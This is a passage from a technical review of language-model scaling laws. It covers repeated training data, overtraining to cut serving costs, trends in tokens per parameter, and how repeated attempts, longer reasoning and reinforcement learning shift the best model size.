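where N is in billions. The largest model had seven parameters per unique token, compared with one for every 20 tokens under the Chinchilla rule, a ratio 140 times higher. There was no sign of a best model size, so the limit in *Practical Scaling Laws* may depend on a fixed training recipe. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve to only four model sizes, though, and its benefits soon run out. The formula gives 3.47 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so even an infinitely large one would gain only about 0.04.

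Training several models separately and averaging their outputs lowered the loss further. Three models of 300 million parameters each beat the limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. The estimated limit for infinitely many models of unlimited size was 3.17, compared with a loss of 3.75 for the best ordinary recipe, which would need 5.17 times as much unique text to match it. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each that were actually trained gave an improvement equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text.

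Running a group of models takes a lot of compute, but the group can serve as a teacher for a single model. A 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by a group of eight kept 83% of the group's improvement. Unlike in the distillation discussed earlier, the teachers were trained on the same limited text, so the gain doesn't depend on a stronger model trained elsewhere.

Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggest that the saving in text stays about the same as datasets grow. If that held at the frontier, a 5.17-fold saving would equal about two years of growth in the demand for text. But frontier datasets are more than 10,000 times larger than any in these experiments, and frontier developers don't have unlimited compute.

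### The compute-data law

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* keeps Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for D_eff but lets the limit on repetition vary:

R_D = K · (U/N)^(−0.42) · N^(−0.41)

The two powers of N almost cancel, so R_D is roughly proportional to U^(−0.42). The value of repetition therefore falls as the dataset grows and barely depends on the model's size. R_D is about 20 for 250 million unique tokens and about 2 for 60 billion, the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a 3-billion-parameter model.

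The paper recommends enough passes over the text to get 90% of the possible benefit. It estimates that this takes four passes for a model of about 3 billion parameters with the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and fewer for larger models and datasets. For the same 3-billion-parameter model, the published coefficients give nearly six. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had 600 million parameters.

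The law also gives the path that reduces loss fastest for a model of fixed size when its developer can buy both compute and fresh text. At first, when both are scarce, the developer should mostly add passes over the existing text. Compute and fresh text should then grow in proportion, and in the last stage fresh text matters most. Measured losses for models of 30 million and 370 million parameters followed a similar path.

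A developer with no more text to buy can't follow the later part of this path. The remaining choice is a larger model, which still reduces the size penalty after repetition stops helping. The law has no overfitting penalty, so it can't predict when a larger model would do harm. This matters less here than in Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, because the paper tuned weight decay and found that heavy repetition needed much more of it.

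### Ten times the compute on the same text

Suppose a developer has 250 million unique tokens and increases the budget from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. This dataset is tiny by current standards, but it is close to the range researchers used to fit these laws. The table gives the split that minimises loss under each law, calculated from the fitted coefficients.

| Law | Dataset | Parameters at 10¹⁸ | Passes at 10¹⁸ | Parameters at 10¹⁹ | Passes at 10¹⁹ |
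|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, original | C4 | 70 million | 9.5 | 190 million | 35 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, refitted | C4 | 47 million | 14 | 190 million | 36 |
| *Practical Scaling Laws* | C4 | 65 million | 10 | 180 million | 38 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | C4 | 42 million | 16 | 170 million | 39 |
| Compute-data law | Dolma-3 | 47 million | 14 | 260 million | 26 |
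| Chinchilla form, counting repeats as fresh | FineWeb | 110 million | 6.1 | 420 million | 16 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, refitted | FineWeb | 150 million | 4.5 | 770 million | 8.7 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | FineWeb | 120 million | 5.6 | 2.9 billion | 2.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, weight decay of 1.0 | FineWeb | 170 million | 3.9 | 1.2 billion | 5.7 |

The original law multiplies parameters by 2.7 and passes by 3.7, so passes grow faster, as it recommends. The refit to C4 runs multiplies parameters by 4.0 and passes by 2.5. Lovelace and colleagues' law for FineWeb shifts much further toward parameters, multiplying them by 24 and cutting passes by more than half.

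At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the four laws fitted to C4 runs give nearly the same result, even though they model overfitting differently. Lovelace and colleagues' formula gives an optimal size of 170 million parameters when fitted to C4 runs and 2.9 billion when fitted to FineWeb runs. The training runs used for fitting therefore explain more of the dispute than the choice of formula does.

The one-constant penalty P is eight times larger on the FineWeb runs than on the C4 runs. Differences in the text are probably not the main reason. When Lovelace and colleagues switched to a much more heavily filtered version of FineWeb, P changed by only 5%, while changing weight decay changed it by a factor of 29. They also used the same learning rate for every model size, and Porian and colleagues' work on the 2020 scaling law showed how much untuned settings can distort estimates of the best split of compute between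 model size and data. Nobody has yet trained models with both recipes on the same text to find out which setting matters.

### Using these laws at frontier scale

The disagreements grow when the laws are extended to frontier datasets. In the earlier example with 1.36 trillion tokens, repeating the text for 2.8 passes lowered the predicted loss by about 0.008 compared with training a larger model for a single pass. Lovelace and colleagues' one-constant penalty would raise the repeated run's loss by 0.001 with the C4 value of P and by 0.008 with the FineWeb value, enough to cancel the benefit. The four-constant versions give penalties of 0.05 and 0.085, many times the benefit.

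The compute-data law also predicts little benefit from repetition at this scale. It gives an R_D of about 0.6, so unlimited repetition would add less than one more pass of fresh text would. All these figures are too uncertain to use for choosing a model size, because they extrapolate from fits on much smaller datasets to more than a trillion unique tokens. The repeated datasets had at most 88 billion unique tokens in the C4 runs and 800 million in the FineWeb runs, and the compute-data law's experiments used at most 30 billion.

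Muennighoff and colleagues' direct result, from models of up to 9 billion parameters, is a safer starting point. It seems reasonable to treat up to four passes over the same text as nearly as good as fresh text, and to assume that further passes add little unless the developer tunes regularisation for them. Villalobos and colleagues' figure of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by 3.7 would count the benefit of repeated passes twice.

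## Adding the cost of running the model

A company with many users has to pay for running its model as well as for training it, and over the model's lifetime this can take more compute than training did. The company may therefore prefer to overtrain a smaller, cheaper model, using extra tokens to make it as good as a larger one. (Overtraining differs from overfitting. With fresh text, the extra tokens keep lowering the loss.)

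### The cheapest model to train and use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far a developer should take this. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, a third of the 6N that training takes. Let D_use be the number of tokens the model will process in service, counting both the users' input and its own output. The developer picks a target loss ℓ and minimises

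6ND + 2N·D_use, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ

Both terms contain N, so 1% more parameters adds 1% to the whole bill. But 1% more training tokens adds 1% only to the training part. At the best split, each must lower the loss by the same amount per unit of compute, which gives

α·A/N^α = (β·B/D^β)·(1 + D_use/(3D))

If the model is never used, the bracket equals 1 and this is the old balance condition. As D_use grows, the bracket grows, and the best choice has a larger size penalty and a smaller data penalty, which means fewer parameters and more training tokens. The shift is small until D_use is comparable to D.

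The equations have no closed-form solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically, using Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients. If a Chinchilla-style model of 30 billion parameters would process 10 trillion tokens in service, they recommend matching it with a model of 13.6 billion parameters trained on 2.84 times as much data, which reduces total compute by 28%. The refitted law gives about 12 billion parameters, 4.2 times the data and a 43% reduction, largely because it prescribes far fewer training tokens for the 30-billion-parameter model.

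The method assumes that demand depends on a model's quality, not its size. Sardana and colleagues note that a smaller model may be used more because it answers faster, which would strengthen the case for overtraining.

### An example at two levels of demand

The model from the first section has 74 billion parameters, 1.36 trillion training tokens and a loss of 1.973. Its developer might expect it to process either 10 trillion or 100 trillion tokens. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 10 trillion in 100 days. Google has since claimed 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). That is about 100 trillion a day, though spread over many models.

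The table gives the cheapest model with the same loss under the refitted law.

| Tokens in use | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Serving compute (FLOP) | Saving over the 74-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 billion | 1.36 trillion | 18 | 6.0 × 10²³ | 0 | – |
| 10 trillion | 35 billion | 3.8 trillion | 108 | 7.9 × 10²³ | 7.0 × 10²³ | 28% |
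| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 13 trillion | 610 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 61% |

In the middle row, the size penalty is 0.104 and the data penalty is 0.052, compared with 0.080 and 0.076 for the original model. Both pairs add up to 0.156, so the loss is the same.

The developer has to choose N and D before knowing the demand, and a wrong guess is expensive. If it builds the 35-billion-parameter model and use reaches 100 trillion tokens, the total bill is 30% higher than it could have been. If it builds the 21-billion-parameter model and use stops at 10 trillion tokens, the bill is 43% higher than it could have been, and slightly higher than with the original 74-billion-parameter model.

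### Tests up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law almost entirely to runs with fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so a recommendation of 610 is an extrapolation. Sardana and colleagues tested such high ratios by training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on web text and code, without repeating any data. Only the 150-million-parameter model was trained on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others stopped at 1,000 or fewer.

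Loss kept falling at every ratio tested, and the average score on a broad set of knowledge, reasoning and language benchmarks kept rising. This is evidence against Harm de Vries's earlier suggestion that a model below about 30% of the Chinchilla size can't match the Chinchilla-size model, however much data it is trained on. It doesn't show that overtraining works equally well for models of the size companies deploy.

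The extra tokens also helped less than a law fitted to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios predicts. Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, then to all their runs. For a 1-billion-parameter model, going from 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by about 0.25 under the first fit and 0.14 under the second. None of the fits described the smallest model's longest runs well, so the formula itself may have the wrong shape at extreme ratios.

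The best model for heavy use is therefore probably somewhat larger than the table suggests. The direction of the shift is well supported, but the estimate of 610 tokens per parameter is much less certain than the estimate of 108.

### Where shrinking the model stops paying

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examines how developers can exchange training compute for inference compute. In its example of overtraining, using 100 times as much training compute would reduce inference compute by a factor of 10 at the same performance.

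Under the refitted law, a smaller model needs more extra training to match a larger one's loss than the earlier fit predicted. The next table shows how much, again starting from the 74-billion-parameter model.

| Size | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Extra training compute for a further 1% cut in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 37 billion | 3.4 trillion | 1.26× | 0.8% |
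| One quarter | 18 billion | 24 trillion | 4.5× | 3.6% |
| One fifth | 15 billion | 96 trillion | 14× | 7.3% |
| One sixth | 12 billion | 970 trillion | 119× | 20% |
| One seventh | 10.5 billion | Not possible | – | – |

Halving the model's size without raising its loss takes little extra training compute, because the loss is nearly flat around the optimum. After that the compute required rises steeply, and a hundredfold increase allows only a sixfold cut in size. More data can't reduce the size penalty, and below about 10.8 billion parameters that penalty alone is larger than the original model's two penalties combined. A model that small can't match the original's loss with any amount of data.

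Villalobos and Atkinson are also more cautious in their summary table than in their illustration. They treat the exchange as efficient only while saving another 1% of inference compute requires less than 6% more training compute. In their calculation with Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients, the limit is a fivefold saving for about 16 times the training compute. With the refitted law, it is a 4.7-fold saving for ten times the training compute, and the model has about 16 billion parameters.

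A developer would probably run out of fresh text before running out of compute, because the model at one sixth of the original size needs about three times the estimated 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. A developer who plans to compress the model to 4 bits has another reason to stop training early, because Kumar and colleagues found that compression damages overtrained models more.

Like overtraining, pruning uses extra training compute to reduce the compute needed to run a model. Villalobos and Atkinson describe a process that repeatedly removes the least important parameters and retrains the rest. Removing 20% of the remaining parameters in each round until a tenth of the original number are left takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. In the largest image models they examined, pruning cut the compute needed to run the model roughly tenfold without hurting performance.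 They warn that combining such methods usually saves less than the separate savings would suggest, since two methods may exploit the same redundancy.

### How to divide the spending

The exchange rate also determines how much of the total compute should go to training. Suppose a 1% cut in inference compute costs x% more training compute. The cut is worth making as long as 1% of the inference bill is larger than x% of the training bill. At the optimum they are equal, so

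inference compute = x · training compute

Epoch AI's rule is that training should get 1/(1 + x) of total compute and inference x/(1 + x), where x is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute needed to replace one of inference. If one order of magnitude of training replaces one of inference, x is 1 and each should get half. A company that used 10²¹ FLOP on training and 100 times as much on inference could then increase training compute tenfold, cut inference compute tenfold, and reduce its total compute by about 80%. If one order of magnitude of training replaces two of inference, x is 0.5 and training should get two thirds.

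Sardana and colleagues' balance condition contains the same rule. In the example with 10 trillion tokens of use, the exchange rate x is 0.88 at the optimum, and serving takes 0.88 times as much compute as training. With 100 trillion tokens, both figures rise to 2.5. So the exchange rate worsens as a developer shrinks the model, rather than being a fixed property of a technology. At very high demand, inference takes most of the compute because shrinking the model further would save little overall.

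Epoch AI argues for splitting compute roughly equally between training and inference, because x would have to be below 0.1 or above 10 for one to use ten times as much as the other. Altman's figure of 100 billion tokens a day is consistent with this. At that rate, OpenAI would have generated about 36 trillion tokens in a year. Models of that period trained on around 10 trillion tokens at three times the compute per token, which is equivalent to generating around 30 trillion tokens.

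The rule covers only the compute used for a model's final training run and for inference. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs. Applying the rule to a company's total compute would therefore overestimate both training and inference compute.

### When serving and training have different prices

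An operation in service can cost more than one in training. A model reads a user's input all at once, which keeps a chip busy, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory. If p is the price of an operation in service relative to one in training, the developer should minimise

6ND + 2p·N·D_use

This has the same effect as multiplying demand by p. If demand is 10 trillion tokens and p is 10, the best model is the one listed in the earlier table for 100 trillion tokens.

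Sardana and colleagues assumed 50% utilisation in training and only 1% when the model generates text, so each operation in generation would take 50 times as much chip time as one in training. For a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that processes 2 trillion tokens, overtraining would save only about 1% of the operations, but at these utilisation rates the Chinchilla model would cost 36% more than the cheapest alternative.

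That 1% is out of date for large services, which process many users' requests together, so each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and calibrated its estimates on 111 measured runs. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, a rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second. If K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, like the original Kimi K2, that is about 32% of the rack's peak speed. Training typically runs at 40% to 60% of peak speed, so for such requests p is probably close to 1.

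Long requests add another cost because the system keeps a cache of intermediate results for all the text the model has read so far, and the chips have to read that cache again for every new token. The size of the cache depends on the length of the text and the design of the model, and only loosely on N. If k is this added cost per token, the serving term becomes (2N + k)·D_use. Because k is treated as independent of N, it drops out of the derivative with respect to N, so it raises the total cost without giving the developer a reason to shrink the model.

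This matters for agents, which carry out long tasks and reread their earlier work at every step. On Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, reading the caches of about 60 users, each with 262,000 tokens of context, takes as long as reading all the model's parameters. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agentic requests now dominate production traffic. For services that handle these requests, 2N·D_use underestimates the bill, but it is still roughly the part of the bill that should influence the choice of N.

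### Tokens per parameter in open-weight models

Developers have moved in the direction Sardana and colleagues recommend. Epoch AI finds that training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, grew 3.1 times a year from 2022 to 2025. Its data include these models:

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
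|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 22 | 22 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 billion | 248 | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 484 | 15.5 |

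The clearest example is Meta's move from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Llama 3-70B came out nine months after Llama 2-70B and has the same number of parameters, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Under the refitted law with p equal to 1, Llama 2-70B was the right size if it would process about 1 trillion tokens in service, and Llama 3-70B was the right size if it would process about 65 trillion. Meta may have had other reasons to keep the size, such as letting other people run the model on modest hardware, so these figures aren't estimates of what Meta forecast.

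The overall trend overstates how much overtraining has increased, because it mixes dense and sparse models. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained on no more tokens per total parameter than LLaMA-65B. The ratio also rose less among very large dense models, from 19 tokens per parameter for Falcon-180B in 2023 to 39 for Llama 3.1-405B. The best evidence of overtraining is the rise among dense models of about 70 billion parameters, from 22 to 248 tokens per parameter in 19 months.

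The ratio appears to have grown more slowly since then. Of the two 2026 models compared earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.7 times as many tokens per active parameter as DeepSeek-V3, and Nemotron 3 Ultra has fewer. Two models can't establish a trend, but extrapolating the growth of 3.1 times a year beyond 2025 would be hard to justify. At that rate, the ratio would rise from Kimi K2's 484 to nearly 5,000 in two years, far outside the range anyone has tested in large models.

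### Frontier models after GPT-4

The best closed models seem to have become smaller for a time. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The developers don't publish these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil says the GPT-4o estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, which would still make the model much smaller than GPT-4.

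Erdil's main explanation is the surge in demand after ChatGPT, which made overtraining worthwhile. Distillation from larger models helped the smaller ones keep their quality. He also cites the switch from the 2020 scaling law to Chinchilla's, long reasoning at inference time, and the growth of synthetic data, which lets a developer use compute to make better tokens instead of training a bigger model. The change of scaling law could happen only once, and Erdil expected demand to grow more slowly after its initial jump. He therefore gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

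Open-weight models have many more total parameters than they did in December 2024, when Erdil named two dense models, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 70B, as the best of them. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a set of measurements from July 2026, covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, several versions of Kimi K2 with a trillion, and MiniMax M3 with 428 billion.

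However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 49 billion active parameters, fewer than either of the two dense models. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters, so the operations needed per token have fallen while the memory needed has risen. The reversal is therefore in total size only, and it gives little support to Erdil's forecast for closed models, whose sizes remain unknown.

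### Cheaper serving against growing demand

Newer chips have improved more at serving than at raw arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and the links between chips as well as by speed. The index estimates how many agentic requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in its cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales and found that the capacity of all AI chips for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

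*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the combined capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supply about 73% of the serving capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic. The index measures what the hardware could do in principle, and in a test with Kimi K3, real throughput was about half the modelled figure.

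Some measured gains are larger than chip specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* found that Nvidia's newer GB300 rack served DeepSeek-V4-Pro with up to 2.31 times the performance per dollar of the GB200, while the specifications implied at most 1.25 times. The GB300's larger memory allowed the model to be spread over the chips more efficiently. Gains from larger memory favour models with many total parameters.

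If we measure training capacity by 8-bit arithmetic, the same stock of chips could do 2.6 times as much training as a year before, or 4.6 times as much serving. On this measure, the relative price of serving, p, fell by a factor of 1.77. In the example with 10 trillion tokens of use, this raises the best model size from 35 billion parameters to 40 billion.

Demand has probably grown faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, was growing about tenfold a year, and estimated that serving capacity was growing 3.4-fold. In October 2026, it reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month, although these researchers are an unusual group with easy access. In the example, a tenfold increase in demand and cheaper serving together lower the best model size from 35 billion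 parameters to 24 billion.

That comparison keeps the target loss fixed, but developers aim for better models every year. Suppose the target loss falls by as much as it would if training compute rose fivefold at the Chinchilla split. The best model then grows from 35 billion to 64 billion parameters and its training data from 3.8 trillion to 13 trillion tokens, so the ratio rises from 108 to about 210 tokens per parameter. The model grows by a factor of 1.8, compared with 2.3 under the Chinchilla law alone.

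With these assumptions, the best ratio rises whenever a model's demand grows more than about 3.9 times a year. Tenfold growth is well above that, but that figure covers all models combined, and a company that releases models more often divides the demand among them. Token counts also overstate the computation required. Quilici and colleagues report that more than 95% of input tokens in their agentic dataset were already in the cache, so the model didn't have to spend 2N FLOPs processing each of them again. If most of the growth comes from such tokens, the demand relevant to choosing N could be growing at close to the break-even rate.

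Limited chip supply is another reason to expect smaller active sizes. Serving ten times the tokens with a model 1.8 times as large would take about 18 times the capacity, but the index shows growth of only 4.6 times. Companies would have to ration use, raise prices or send most requests to smaller models. Epoch AI expects everyday users to shift to smaller models.

The advantage from better serving hardware may also shrink. According to iXBT, chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much serving capacity as those sold a year earlier. With the computing power of newly sold chips growing about 2.5 times a year, p would fall by a factor of only about 1.3. The best ratio would then rise if demand for the model grew more than about 2.9 times a year.

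## Adjusting for reasoning, post-training and the intended use

The Chinchilla law is used to choose the model that best predicts general text. Customers want correct answers, working programs and finished tasks, and the best model for those may have a different size. Developers also decide things the law doesn't cover, such as how many attempts the model makes at a question and how much compute to use for post-training.

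### Facts need more parameters, code needs more tokens

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues tested whether the best model size depends on the skill. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers in 19 test sets, each on either factual questions or programming. For each test set and budget, they fitted a parabola to loss against model size and took its lowest point as the best size.

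Compared with the best model for general text at the same compute budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on fewer tokens, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more. The pattern also held in test sets the researchers had set aside to check it.

The researchers attribute this to facts being harder to compress than code. A model has to store each birth date separately, while one rule of a programming language applies to many programs. Consistent with this, tests that included rarer programming languages favored larger models than tests of Python alone. The researchers used code as a stand-in for reasoning, so the result may not apply to other kinds of reasoning.

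The best model size also depends on the training mix. The standard mix had 58% text rich in facts and 20% code. At the smallest compute budget, the researchers varied the share of code from 11% to over 80% and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. More code raised the best model size for programming, and more factual text raised it for factual questions. At equal shares, factual questions still needed more parameters than programming. The best sizes were the same when the mix had about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

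Adding more code to the training data each year can change the best model size for programming, even if the architecture and optimizer stay the same. Roberts and colleagues warn that choosing the model size before the data mix may result in a model of the wrong size.

### How the validation text changes the answer

Researchers usually fit a scaling law to the loss on a validation set, which is text kept out of training. Roberts and colleagues compared three such sets: FineWeb, its educational subset FineWeb-Edu, and the code collection The Stack. On the standard mix at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the best model size differed by over 30% depending on the set. With some other mixes, the gap reached almost 50%. The gap was smaller at the three largest compute budgets, but still above 10%.

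Loss on the two FineWeb sets tracked loss on factual questions, and loss on The Stack tracked loss on programming. The gaps between the sets therefore also roughly measure how much the two skills differ.

The table shows what such gaps mean at a fixed budget. The last column uses the refitted Chinchilla law.

| Increase in model size | Tokens per parameter, starting from 20 | Compute wasted if the smaller size was right |
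|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 0.3% |
| 30% | 12 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 9 | 6% |

Choosing the wrong validation set wastes little compute, but it can cut the recommended ratio by more than half. Two scaling laws fitted in different years could differ this much just because one team tested on web pages and the other on code. The waste may be larger for accuracy than for loss. Accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, and Roberts and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that large models may be on the steep part of the curve, where a small difference in loss changes the score more.

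### Choosing the model and the number of attempts together

A developer can also improve results by letting a model attempt each question several times. A smaller model gets more attempts for the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, a later study with the same lead author, add this to the Chinchilla formula. Their Train-to-Test law is

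L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + H/k^η

where k is the number of attempts, and H and η are fitted constants. L is based on the probability that at least one attempt is correct. The developer minimises it subject to two limits:

6ND ≤ training budget

2Nk ≤ inference budget per token

An inference budget of 140 billion FLOP per token pays for one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model or ten attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model. If the developer uses both budgets fully, choosing N settles D and k, and the best size satisfies

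α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β + η·H/k^η

The last term is new, and it means that a larger model leaves compute for fewer attempts as well as fewer training tokens. The best model is therefore smaller than under the Chinchilla law. Unlike the lifetime cost calculation in the previous section, this calculation doesn't depend on how many people use the model. A research tool with few users could still need heavy overtraining if it makes hundreds of attempts at each problem.

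A second version of the law predicts the share of questions solved. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Using the average p in this formula overestimates the share solved, because questions differ in difficulty. With p = 10% for every question, ten attempts solve 65% of them. If p is 20% for half the questions and zero for the rest, the average is the same but ten attempts solve only 45%. The second version therefore estimates how p varies across questions.

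### Small models tested with repeated attempts

Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Porian and colleagues had trained 85 of them for their study of the 2020 law, and the new study added 21 that were more heavily overtrained. When fitted only to the older models, the loss version predicted the new ones with an average error of 2.8%, compared with 8.4% for the version based on the share solved.

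The study then compared the best overtrained model with the best model from the standard range, with budgets of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token for inference. The table shows results for four of the eight tasks. The number of attempts and the tokens per parameter follow from these budgets and the model sizes.

| Task | Overtrained model | Tokens per parameter | Attempts | Solved | Standard model | Attempts | Solved |
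|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reasoning | 37 million | 3,100 | 27 | 57.9% | 901 million | 1 | 18.4% |
| Missing last word (LAMBADA) | 37 million | 3,100 | 27 | 49.9% | 455 million | 2 | 27.3% |
| Simple knowledge | 84 million | 600 | 12 | 14.6% | 901 million | 1 | 5.8% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 149 million | 190 | 7 | 0.14% | 611 million | 2 | 0.07% |

The best models on all eight tasks were overtrained, with 190 to 3,100 tokens per parameter. The best model for simple knowledge was larger than the best for simple reasoning, which fits the earlier finding about facts, although the study included only a few sizes. Extrapolated to 10²⁵ FLOP, both versions of the law still give an optimum far above 20 tokens per parameter.

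These results assume there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Automated tests can often check a program, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. Without such a check, a user picking one of ten answers at random does no better than with a single attempt. For open-ended questions, the law therefore overstates the value of a small model with many attempts.

The tasks were also easy and the models tiny by current standards. After fine-tuning on three of the tasks, the overtrained models still performed better, but the recommended amount of overtraining was somewhat lower. The researchers connect this to earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which developers use to train most reasoning models. It seems reasonable to use the law as evidence in favor of smaller models when attempts are easy to check, but not to apply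 its ratios to a frontier model.

### Exchanging training for longer reasoning

Reasoning models also use test-time compute, because they write out a long chain of steps before they answer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models' benchmark scores with the number of tokens they used to reach them.

He estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million tokens to reach a score of 70%, compared with 111,300 for models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is somewhat less than his estimate.

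These figures also count tokens instead of operations. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model with a tenth of the training compute is about 3.3 times smaller, so it uses proportionally less compute per token. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only about 4.4 times the compute. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, so some of their advantage may come from better methods.

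Longer reasoning can't replace training indefinitely. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every half-year he examined, though that number generally grew over time. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, shows similar diminishing returns. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists its Intelligence Index scores as 43 at low effort, 52 at medium and 57 at maximum.

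The gain from extra tokens also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose 5.15 times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks, which often involve longer tasks.

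This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The two models have 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion active parameters, and by the usual compute formula, the larger one also trained on about six times as many tokens. But there is a simple reason to expect the pattern. If a small model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 tries, a hundred attempts give it about a 1% chance of solving it. A larger model that succeeds once in 20 tries has about a 40% chance after ten attempts. So developers who care about hard, long tasks should not shift as far toward small models as the Train-to-Test results imply.

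### Reinforcement learning and pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers do this after pre-training, using compute that could have been used to pre-train a larger model or to train on more text.

At first, extra spending on post-training brought much higher returns than extra spending on pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers had spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With new methods that appeared around September 2024, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. For a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million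 for tripling pre-training.

If each tripling of pre-training or post-training compute improves performance by the same amount, the best split is half and half, because the last dollar spent on each then adds the same improvement. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million post-training budget would reach $200 million in eight months, and the same improvement would then cost 100 times as much. This agrees with Epoch AI's view in September 2025 that such growth couldn't last much more than a year.

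The half-and-half split is only an illustration. Reinforcement learning has no agreed equivalent of the Chinchilla law for pre-training. Deriving one would require measuring how performance changes with reinforcement learning compute for several base models, because measurements on a single model can't show whether additional money would be better spent on a larger model.

Reinforcement learning also changes the best size of the base model, because its cost grows with N just as the cost of serving users does. If the number of tokens generated doesn't depend on N, the balance condition becomes

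α·A/N^α = (β·B/D^β)·(1 + R)

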